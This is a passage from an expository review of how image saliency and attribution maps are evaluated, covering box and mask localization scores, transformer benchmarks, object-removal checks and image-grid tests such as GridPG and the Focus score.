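The size of the target also affects rank scores. In the CLEVR-XAI experiments, Integrated Gradients had an average rank accuracy of 0.53 over all correctly answered questions, and 0.65 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels. LRP's rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. Some of the gain for Integrated Gradients may be due to chance, since a larger target includes more of the pixels that a method ranks highly by mistake.

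A reported chance level can also help check the experiment. Iwana and colleagues give an accuracy close to zero for random points at every cutoff. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, because the share of random points that land in an ImageNet box should be about the share of the image that the box covers.

Beating chance is still a modest achievement, because a map that always highlights the centre, like the baseline in the 2016 experiments, would usually beat it too.

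### A benchmark with boxes and masks

Nishankar and colleagues published their comparison of 13 methods on eight networks in August 2026. One network is ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the other seven are vision transformers or hybrids of the two designs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. Eleven methods work on all eight networks, and the other two work only on ViT-B/16, which has the original transformer design.

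The team used the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images throughout and explained each network's predicted class. They recorded whether the peak of each map lay in the smallest box around the object's mask. For six of the methods, they also calculated the energy score with the exact mask.

The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. The masks covered 18%. Part of the difference comes from the background in the corners of a box. Photographs with several objects may also contribute, because one box around two dogs at opposite ends of a sofa also contains most of the sofa.

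On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods hit the box in at least 92% of the images. Grad-CAM and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, had the highest hit rate, 98%. The two lowest, the plain gradient and RISE, reached 82%. With 1,000 images, a hit rate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference between 97% and 98% could be due to chance.

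The table shows both scores for four of the methods. The first number in each cell is the share of peaks inside the box, and the second is the energy score with the mask.

| Network | Gradient | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
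| PVT-v2 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| *Chance* | *0.61 / 0.18* | *0.61 / 0.18* | *0.61 / 0.18* | *0.61 / 0.18* |

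Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B falls to 0.51 with the mask, so about half of its attribution lies off the object. No method exceeds 0.60 on any network. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance comes largely from the box test, since VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks with masks. VarGrad may have its own advantage, because its values are variances, which are in squared units, and squaring tends to raise the energy score of a map whose highest values are already on the object.

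The drop from 1.00 to 0.51 also combines two changes, from a box to a mask and from the peak to the whole map. *Playing the network backward* allows a rough separation of the two, because it tests whether the peak lies inside an ImageNet-S mask. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.873 on that test. In the August benchmark, it scored 0.98 for the peak in the box and 0.58 for the energy in the mask. The two papers used different selections of images and different trained copies of the network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scoring the whole map instead of the peak accounts for more of the drop than replacing the box with a mask.

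The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. On four of the transformers, the plain gradient's peak lands in the box about as often as a random point would (0.58 to 0.65), but its energy scores are between 0.28 and 0.32, well above the chance level of 0.18. These maps seem to contain some information about the object's location that a noisy peak hides. Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 is a more extreme case, as its peak misses the box in half of the images, but 44% of its attribution lies on the object.

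### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

Researchers often compare methods on one or two convolutional networks and recommend the winner for networks in general. To test whether this is justified, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by their box scores and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of rankings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The mean was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between the rankings on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

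Some of this disagreement could come from the test, because when many methods score between 0.92 and 0.98, sampling noise can change their order and lower the correlation between rankings. In the team's significance test, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the best average rank. But with only eight networks as data points, the significance test could distinguish SmoothGrad only from the plain gradient and Input×Gradient.

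However, the largest changes are too big to be noise, and they also appear with masks. Grad-CAM shares first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2 on both scores. Its energy score on EfficientViT-B2, 0.27, is not far above chance. The team attributes the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention and gives every position in the last feature maps a receptive field covering the whole image. In 20 images, these feature maps were much flatter than Swin-B's, with a spatial coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.29 against 0.56. Grad-CAM relies on a high value at a position reflecting what is in that part of the image, which is less likely to hold if every position already contains information from the rest of the image.

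### Ties and resolution

When several pixels tie for the maximum, Quantus counts a hit if any of them lies on the object, which favours methods that score whole patches. In the experiments in *Playing the network backward*, the tied region for KernelSHAP had a median size of a little over 1,000 pixels. A square of that size is 32 pixels wide, so its centre could be almost 16 pixels outside the object and the map would still score a hit. This is about the same tolerance as the original game's 15-pixel margin, but a method whose maximum is a single pixel gets none.

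One test in the paper picked one of the tied pixels at random, and the other averaged every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells before looking for the peak. Both tests used masks for 565 images from ImageNet-S. The table gives some of the results. LRP-γ is a form of LRP that gives more weight to positive contributions, and TIBAV is a method for transformers that scores 16-by-16-pixel patches.

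| Network | Method | Tied pixels (median) | Any tied pixel | Random tied pixel | Common grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP | 1,014 | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
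| ResNet-50 | LIME | 1,058 | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-γ | 1 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.919 |

KernelSHAP has the highest hit rate on both networks under the Quantus rule but loses its lead under either alternative. On ViT-B/16, LRP-γ goes from almost 9 points behind KernelSHAP under the Quantus rule to more than 6 points ahead on the common grid. The change is even larger on VGG-16, where LRP-γ has the lowest hit rate (0.692) under the Quantus rule but comes within 2 points of the highest on the common grid (0.908 against 0.924).

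TIBAV's score does not change on the common grid, because its map already consists of cells of that size. This suggests that the grid test still counts a hit if any part of the winning cell touches the object, but now every method benefits from that leniency. Averaging also removes isolated high pixels, which probably explains why SmoothGrad gains so much. The common grid seems the fairest way to test which method identifies roughly the right part of a photograph. It would be a poor choice if the maps were used for their fine detail.

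The energy score needs no rule for ties. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP scored 0.565 and LRP-γ scored 0.644. A method proposed in the paper scored highest, at 0.711, but its peaks hit the object less often than those of KernelSHAP, LIME, TIBAV or LRP-γ.

Resolution affects the energy score in another way. Several networks in the August benchmark have final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image. Suppose an object of 40 by 40 pixels is centred on one cell, and Grad-CAM gives all its attribution to that cell. Bilinear enlargement turns the cell into a peak that slopes down to zero 32 pixels away in each direction. Along one axis, the share of the attribution within 20 pixels of the centre is

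$$1 - \left(\frac{32 - 20}{32}\right)^2 \approx 0.86$$

and the share inside the square object is $0.86^2$, or about 74%. Grad-CAM could hardly do better on this object, but it loses a quarter of its score to the enlargement. For a centred square object at least 64 pixels wide, the loss disappears. The average mask in the benchmark has the area of a square 95 pixels wide, so the coarse grid should mainly hurt Grad-CAM on small or thin objects. It can't explain why the gradient methods, which work at the full resolution of the image, also stayed below 0.60.

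## When the labelled object is not what the model uses

The gradient methods may have stayed below 0.60 because their maps were inaccurate, or because the maps correctly showed that the networks responded to a lot of background. Researchers who read a high score as a sign of faithfulness are relying on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. The annotation marks the object that the class label names.
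2. The model's score for the class depends mostly on the pixels of that object.
3. A faithful map is highest where the score depends most on the input.
4. So a faithful map is highest inside the annotation.

A faithful map will almost certainly have its peak inside the annotation if the three premises hold for a photograph, but each premise fails for some photographs. Choosing a method by its score also requires the converse, that a map with its peak inside the annotation is probably faithful, which does not follow from the premises.

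### What an annotation marks

Boxes can be loose, and labels can be missing or open to dispute. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge whether a network's ImageNet labels were correct. Some people were shown similar training photographs to help them. When they judged wrongly on images where the network's confidence was close to 50%, the official label was debatable in about 63% of cases.

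More careful annotation would fix most of this, but even a perfect box marks the object the label names, which may not be the evidence for the label. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million stock photographs to predict some 18,000 tags. In a picture of two adults and a child, the map for "couple" covered the two adults, while the map for "father" mostly covered the child. An annotator would mark the man as the father, but little about a man's body shows that he is a father, and a child next to him is fairly good evidence.

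### Classifiers that rely on other objects

Zhang and colleagues took the "father" map as a sign of what the network had learned. But they wrote that the network's attention "falsely focuses" in the "sink" map, which peaked on a tap, and in a similar map for skis and ski poles. That makes sense because their main aim was to locate objects. To test whether the network relied on the sink or the tap, one could remove the sink from the photograph and see whether the "sink" score falls.

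Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran this kind of test on COCO. They trained a VGG-19-based classifier to recognise the dataset's 80 categories. They then made several copies of each test photograph, removing a different kind of object from each copy. They cut the object out with COCO's masks and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. They did not remove objects that covered 30% or more of the image, because the second network would have had to generate too much of the image.

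Let $S_c(I)$ be the classifier's score for class $c$ on photograph $I$, and let $I - a$ be the photograph without object $a$. The team's requirement was that

$$S_c(I - a) \ge S_c(I - c)$$

for every other object $a$. A desk with a mouse but no keyboard, for example, should get a higher "mouse" score than the same desk with a keyboard but no mouse. Subtracting both sides from $S_c(I)$ gives

$$S_c(I) - S_c(I - a) \le S_c(I) - S_c(I - c)$$

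so the requirement fails exactly when removing some other object lowers the score more than removing the labelled one. A map that scored each object by the effect of removing it would then peak on the other object, and the Pointing Game would count a miss.

The requirement failed in about 34% of cases. For "mouse" it failed in more than 90%, although the classifier recognised photographs with a mouse well (average precision 0.88, where 1 is perfect). It also failed in more than 50% of cases for several other classes with high precision, including "keyboard", "tennis racket" and "sink". In one photograph, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 when only the keyboard was removed, but 1.99 when only the monitors were removed.

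The result for "sink" fits the suspicion about the tap. COCO has no category for taps, so Shetty and colleagues could not remove them separately. A tap left in the picture might have kept the score high after the sink was removed. But their classifier was not one of the networks from 2016, so this does not prove that the earlier map was right.

The 34% figure is a rough estimate of how often the second premise fails. It may be too high, because a photograph with many objects has many chances to break the rule, some of them through noise. When the team compared $S_c(I - c)$ with the average score of the other copies instead of the lowest, the failure rate was 24%. The filled holes could also have disturbed the classifier. The team's evidence against this comes from a related experiment on networks that label every pixel. Most removals in that experiment had little effect on other classes and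 a few had large effects, whereas artefacts should have caused damage more evenly. The estimate may also be too low, because the test does not cover cues such as scenery and lighting.

Shetty and colleagues then trained a second classifier on edited photographs, with a penalty for breaking the rule. The failure rate fell to 25% overall, and from 95% to less than 36% for "mouse". Mean average precision on the ordinary test set stayed at 0.60. The annotations are the same for both classifiers, but a faithful attribution method should get a higher localization score on the second.

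Context matters less in some tasks. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016) describes training networks to decide whether there is a car at the centre of an overhead image, with different amounts of the surroundings hidden. Accuracy rose until a square of 192 by 192 pixels was visible, but networks that saw only a little context already did well. The paper suggests context may help only in the hardest 1% or 2% of cases. Each amount of context had its own network, so the experiment measured how much a network needs the surroundings. A network that sees the surroundings might still use them, even if the car alone would be enough.

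*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* gives a more extreme example of accuracy without reliance on objects. An untrained VGG-16 network classified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. After the experimenters changed the images in ways people could not see, the same untrained network classified 99.96% correctly. (A trained VGG-16 gets 72% on the original images.) The untrained network had not learned to recognise objects, so there is no reason to expect its evidence to lie on them. Its Grad-CAM maps looked poor compared with the trained network's, and a test with boxes would have counted this as a fault in Grad-CAM. The experiment shows that a network can be almost perfectly accurate without having learned to recognise objects, though it doesn't show that those maps were faithful.

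### More than one kind of importance

Even if the class score depends mostly on the object, the peak of a faithful map could lie elsewhere, because methods measure different kinds of dependence. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to an input is its weight, while the input's contribution to the score is its weight times its value. A dark background pixel with value 0.1 and weight 2 contributes 0.2, and a bright object pixel with value 1 and weight 0.5 contributes 0.5. The gradient ranks the background pixel higher and Input×Gradient ranks the object pixel higher, but both describe the model correctly.

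A similar issue arises with the linear digit classifier whose Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. The experimenters changed the weight of the top left pixel for all ten digits at once, so that the pixel contributed more to each digit's score than any other pixel. But it added the same amount to every score, so it didn't affect which digit the model chose. A map of one logit should therefore peak in that corner, while a map explaining why the model chose 7 rather than 1 should assign the corner no importance.

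Importance can also mean that a feature is enough to produce the output, or that the output would change without it. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, compared these two meanings by gradually replacing a photograph with a neutral image, such as a blurred copy. They looked for the order of replacement that preserved the class score longest and the order that destroyed it fastest. The parts replaced last in the first order were often not the parts replaced first in the second. Some classifications were so secure that any of several features could sustain them, and others were so fragile that it hardly mattered which part was replaced first.

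In a photograph of two sheep, either sheep may be enough for a high "sheep" score, so removing one of them changes little. A method that scores each region by the effect of removing it would therefore give both sheep low scores, and a patch of grass whose removal makes a small difference might score highest.

Sagemüller and Verdier also tried their own method in the Pointing Game, on 1,000 COCO photographs with ResNet-50. It scored 49.3%, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM and 26.0% for the image centre. They say the lower score might mean that their method is more sensitive to odd behaviour in the classifier. They may be right, but the Pointing Game can't distinguish this from ordinary error. They also note that the maps that miss may be the most informative, since those could reveal a classifier using the background.

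### Comparing methods on the same model

A map can also hit an object without describing the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* mentions edge detectors, which would score well in the Pointing Game although they don't use the classifier. The paper doesn't report a score for one, but plain Excitation Backprop scored 76.9% on VOC07 with VGG16, even though its maps of that network barely depend on the class. The contrastive version scored only 3 points more, although the gap was almost 12 points on the difficult subset.

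A defender of the Pointing Game could accept all this and still trust its rankings, because benchmarks compare methods on one fixed model with one set of annotations. If the model uses the background in a fifth of the photographs, every method is tested on those same photographs. The scores may all be too low, but the best method should still come first. Sagemüller and Verdier argue more cautiously that the high scores of existing methods suggest classifiers often do rely on the objects, so a useful new method should score roughly as well.

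Testing methods on the same model and annotations doesn't guarantee the right ranking, because the errors may not cancel out. Suppose a model relies on the labelled object in 80% of photographs and on context in the other 20%. A perfectly faithful method would score 80%, while a program that finds the named object and ignores the model would score 100%.

A small formula shows when the defence works. Let $q$ be the share of photographs in which the model relies on context, and let $f$ be the share in which the method finds what the model relied on. When the method fails, its peak lands on the labelled object anyway with probability $b$. If failures are equally common in both kinds of photograph, the expected score is

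$$f(1 - q) + (1 - f)\,b$$

A more faithful method gets a higher score only if $b < 1 - q$, that is, if failed maps hit the object less often than the model uses it. With $q = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, a method that is right half the time scores 55% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 75%, so the ranking is correct. But if the weaker method's failures always land on the object, it scores 90% and ranks above the more faithful one.

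The defence is therefore stronger for methods that fail by producing noise than for methods that drift towards conspicuous objects or the middle of the picture. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on VOC07, so $b$ is about 0.7 for a method that defaults to the centre. Greater faithfulness would raise that method's score only if the network relied on the labelled object more than 70% of the time. On COCO, pointing at the centre scores 27.7%, so the threshold falls to about 28%.

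### Is good localization useful anyway?

For some purposes, such as photo search, a saliency map only needs to find the object, and it doesn't matter whether the network's output really depended on that region. Zhang and colleagues used their tag network, which was trained without annotated boxes, to match phrases from captions to regions of 1,000 photographs. The correct region was among the five best candidates for 49.9% of the phrases. A competing method trained on annotated pairs of phrases and regions reached 50.3% with the same candidate boxes.

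It is less clear that good localization helps people to judge a classifier, which is what Nguyen and colleagues tested. They showed 320 members of the public an image with the label and confidence of a ResNet-34 network, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap or three similar training photographs. One type of heatmap came from PoolNet, a program that highlights the most conspicuous object and knows nothing about the classifier. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, which means that small alterations had made the network misclassify them. The table shows how often participants were right, in percent:

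| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and PoolNet | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. When the team excluded the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match the real ImageNet, participants who saw any of the three heatmaps did better than those who saw only the confidence. PoolNet's heatmaps were among the three, so a heatmap can apparently help people even if it contains no information about the classifier.

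The team also checked whether maps with better localization led participants to better decisions, using Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations on 150 correctly classified images from each dataset. The highest correlation between Pointing Game hits and participants' accuracy was 0.21, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations for all the localization measures were between −0.12 and 0.07.

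Noise may have hidden part of a real relationship, since some images had only two participants for each type of map. Every label in this part of the analysis was correct, so the results show only whether good localization makes people more willing to accept a correct label, not whether a map that highlights the background helps them notice a mistake. Still, the results give little support for using the Pointing Game as a proxy for usefulness.

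Showing that an explanation helps users would not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

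### Human rationales and maps trained to match them

Jacovi and Goldberg take the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from earlier work by Herman (2017) and by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). In language research, the equivalent of a box around a sheep is a rationale, a passage that an annotator has marked as the reason for a label. In a negative film review, the rationale might be the words "a waste of two hours". A model may have classified the review as negative based on the director's name instead, so agreement with the rationale tests plausibility.

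ERASER, a benchmark of human rationales that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, measures this agreement separately from faithfulness. Its two measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when the words that the explanation ranks highest are deleted, and sufficiency, which is how little the output changes when only those words are kept.

Some researchers train systems to produce the explanations that people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human explanations and writes one for each of a model's outputs. Its explanations will probably be plausible, but the training does not make them faithful.

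Image researchers have methods with a similar risk, such as GradMask and GAIN, which use annotated regions to guide a classifier's maps during training. A simple version would minimise

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(1 - E)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $E$ is the energy score and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The hope is that the classifier will stop using the background. This may happen, and it would be a real improvement. But training rewards any change that raises $E$, including changes that leave the classifier's evidence as it was.

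This can happen with Grad-CAM because a position in the last feature maps can have a receptive field that covers most of the image. The network could therefore carry information about the grass to the positions over the sheep and base its output on the values there. The Grad-CAM map would then lie on the sheep even though the output still depended on the grass. Testing on new photographs would not expose this, because the network could do the same with them. Once the energy score is part of the training objective, it is no longer an independent check on what the model uses, so another test is needed, such as removing the grass.

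Tuning an attribution method until its localization score is high creates a milder version of the problem. Sagemüller and Verdier say several teams appear to have chosen their settings using the Pointing Game.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined a training method that changes a classifier's maps without using annotations. It requires the Grad-CAM map to move with the image, so that flipping a brain scan from left to right also flips the map. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of tumour, with and without this requirement, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They used radiologists' outlines of the tumours only for testing.

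The averages over five splits of the patients were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Pointing Game | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Energy score | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The last three rows are tests of faithfulness. Insertion restores the highest-ranked pixels first and records the class probability. Deletion removes those pixels first, and region removal does the same with patches of the image. Both localization scores improved clearly, but one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For meningioma tumours, the pattern was reversed, with worse insertion and better deletion.

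The changes in insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the variation between the five splits, so the study does not rule out a modest gain in faithfulness. It also used only one attribution method and one random seed. Akter and colleagues rightly conclude only that the gain in localization is not evidence of a gain in faithfulness.

The second premise is also doubtful for their dataset. Earlier research had shown that a classifier can distinguish the tumour types using information other than the tumour itself, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the peaks hit the tumour in only 7% and 13% of the images. This may be because the maps were poor or because the networks identified the tumour type from the slice.

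### Ranking models by their localization scores

Localization scores can also compare models if the attribution method is held fixed. This assumes that a higher score shows that a model uses the right evidence. If so, a different attribution method should rank the models in roughly the same order.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, report a check of this kind on six concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as the parts of an animal, and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. The team calculated energy scores for the concepts with Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, and then the rank correlations between the resulting orders of the six models:

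| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM agree best, as expected, because the first contains the second. On the bird dataset, the MCBM model ranked last under both methods (0.26 and 0.53) but tied for first under Input×Gradient (0.29).

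Six models are too few for precise correlations, and some of the differences between models are tiny. On Pascal-Part, the Input×Gradient scores all lie between 0.048 and 0.059, so small errors could easily change the ranking as well as the correlations. The absolute scores depend even more on the saliency method. The basic model scored 0.28 on birds with Grad-CAM and 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM. Alshami and colleagues include the energy score in a summary measure of how risky it is to correct a model's concepts by hand. Switching between these two methods would change that measure by 0.37 without any change to the model.

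Their broader claim, that the models often predict concepts without using the right part of the image, has better support. Scores on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part were low with all three attribution methods. The team also tested models without saliency maps, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method. When bird images were edited to replace one attribute with another, the models recognised the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, although most had a concept accuracy of about 95% on ordinary photographs. They seem to have learned which attributes usually go together in a species.

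### Removing the object and removing the background

An experimenter can check the second premise for each photograph before scoring any maps. The model needed the object if removing it lowers the class score, and the object was enough if the score does not fall when everything else is removed. These tests are the image versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to the annotated region instead of the region a map highlights.

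Both checks are necessary. If the "sink" score falls when the sink is removed, it might also fall when the tap is removed, if the network needs to see the two together. If the score stays high when only the sink is visible, it might also stay high when only the tap is visible. When a photograph passes both checks, a map that peaks on the background is probably wrong, and the experimenter can fairly count it as a miss.

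Hits are harder to interpret, because a program that ignores the model would also hit the objects in these photographs. Photographs that fail the tests can help. In many of the desk scenes that Shetty and colleagues edited, removing some other object lowered the "mouse" score more than removing the mouse did. If that object was the monitor, a faithful map of the "mouse" score should highlight the monitor more than the mouse, and an experimenter could score the map against COCO's mask for the monitor. A program that simply finds the mouse would fail on these photographs, so a method could do well on both sets only by following the model.

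Another control is to replace the weights of the classification head with random numbers. If the saliency map stays the same, it cannot be explaining the class score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the map stays the same for methods that derive it from the main patterns in a network's feature maps without using gradients. Such a method might still point at objects reliably.

Removing parts of an image has its own problems. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports that VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet images fell faster when pixels were deleted in random order than in Grad-CAM's order. Scattered holes probably damage the whole image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a compact patch, so the result is hardly evidence that random maps are more faithful. Removing a whole object and filling the gap does less damage of this kind, but it is difficult with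 large objects, and removing the background means replacing most of the picture. DiFull cuts connections inside the network instead of editing photographs.

Removal tests also require the experimenter to adopt one meaning of importance, and they show which object mattered but not which of its pixels did. That may be good enough for many uses. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be faithful everywhere, and would rather know the tasks and inputs for which it is faithful enough. Removal tests can sort photographs in this way, but the experimenter has to repeat them for every classifier, because a new network may rely on different objects in the same photographs.

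## Image grids: using class labels to say where the evidence is

Saliency maps can also be judged against a larger region that includes the background, which takes less work than removal tests. If a photograph of a sheep is one cell in a grid of unrelated photographs, the evidence for "sheep" should be somewhere in that cell, whether the network responds to the animal or to the pasture, so the class label is enough to identify the correct region.

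### How the grid test works

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used such a test to evaluate CoDA-Nets, networks whose outputs can be broken down exactly into contributions from the pixels. They joined nine small images in a 3×3 grid, with each class appearing at most once, and gave the grid to the network. They made a map for one of the classes and measured how much of the map's positive attribution lay on the image of that class.

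Later papers call this the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, although it uses the whole map and not just the peak. For a grid of $n \times n$ images, the score of image $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_{n^2}}$$

where $T_j$ is the total positive attribution on image $x_j$, with negative values counted as zero. This is the energy score for positive attributions, with the cell as the reference region.

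Suppose a 2×2 grid shows a sheep, a piano, a teapot and a bus. In the map for "sheep", the positive attributions add up to 6 in the sheep's cell, 2 in the piano's and 1 in each of the others. The score is 6/10, or 0.6. A uniform map would score 0.25 on this grid and $1/n^2$ on an $n×n$ grid. A score of 0.4 is therefore more impressive on a 3×3 grid, where a uniform map would score 0.11, than on a 2×2 grid.

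The chance level of a grid test doesn't depend on the size of the object, unlike that of a box test. The grid also removes the advantage of methods that ignore the class. If a method returns the same map for all four classes in a grid, its four scores add up to 1, so their average is 0.25. An edge detector or a program that highlights whatever is most conspicuous would therefore score at chance. However, a program that recognised sheep without using the model would still get a perfect score.

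The generous reference makes the test coarse. A map that puts all its attribution on a strip of sky above the sheep scores 1, even if the sky did not affect the network's output.

### The confidence filter and the two dogs

If a network cannot recognise the sheep photograph on its own, there is no reason to expect the "sheep" map to highlight it. Böhle and colleagues therefore used only the images with the highest scores for their true class, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImagenet. Rao and colleagues used a now common form of the test, with 2×2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network classifies with at least 0.99 confidence, and made 2,000 maps per method.

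They expect this filter to ensure that each cell contains strong evidence for its own class and little evidence for the others. The first is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from high confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A confidence of 0.99 means the top logit exceeds each of the others by at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, but the second-highest logit could still be high.

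This matters because of how the network combines the cells. If it scores every position and then averages the scores, the logit of a class for the whole grid is roughly the mean of that class's logits for the separate images, ignoring what leaks across the borders:

$$S^c(\text{grid}) \approx \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n^2} S^c(x_j)$$

As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a beagle has a "beagle" logit of 20, and a photograph of a foxhound has a "foxhound" logit of 20 and a "beagle" logit of 15. If the foxhound photograph's other logits are negligible, its confidence is about 0.993, so it passes the filter. When the two photographs share a grid with a piano and a bus, whose "beagle" logits are 0, the grid's "beagle" logit is (20 + 15 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8.75. The foxhound contributes 15/35 of this, or 43%. A map that divided the logit accurately between the cells would score only 0.57,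 while a map that assigned all of it to the beagle would score 1.

Rao and colleagues show a real case in a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classified both correctly as single images, but the Occlusion map for the first dog's class highlighted both dogs. Because Occlusion hides parts of the image, this map is fairly direct evidence that the second dog raised that class's logit. GridPG still counts the attribution on the second dog as an error.

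Such grids are not rare. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if every class were equally likely, about one 2×2 grid in fourteen would contain at least two dogs. Shared backgrounds can cause the same problem, for example when a sheep and a tractor both stand on grass. An experimenter could reject grids in which the model gives one image a high logit for another image's class. DiFull avoids the problem by disconnecting the other cells from the logit being explained.

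### Mosaics and the Focus score

Image grids differ from the single photographs on which the tested networks were trained. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* that this is a minor problem. Each image in their mosaics is intact and has the size the network was trained on, so only the pixels along the borders are unusual. They consider this an advantage over tests that delete pixels.

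The argument works well for the early layers of a convolutional network, where most receptive fields lie within one image. It is weaker for late layers, whose receptive fields can span several images, and for the classification head, which receives an average over four unrelated scenes. A method that can separate a sheep from a piano in a grid may still fail to separate a sheep from a sheepdog in an ordinary photograph.

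Their mosaics contain two images of the target class and two of other classes, in random positions. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target images, so chance level is 0.5. The table shows some of their average scores. MIT67 is a dataset of indoor scenes such as classrooms, where it would be hard to draw a box around "the object".

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | LRP | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
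|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats, VGG16 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MIT67, VGG16 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MIT67, ResNet-18 | 76% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
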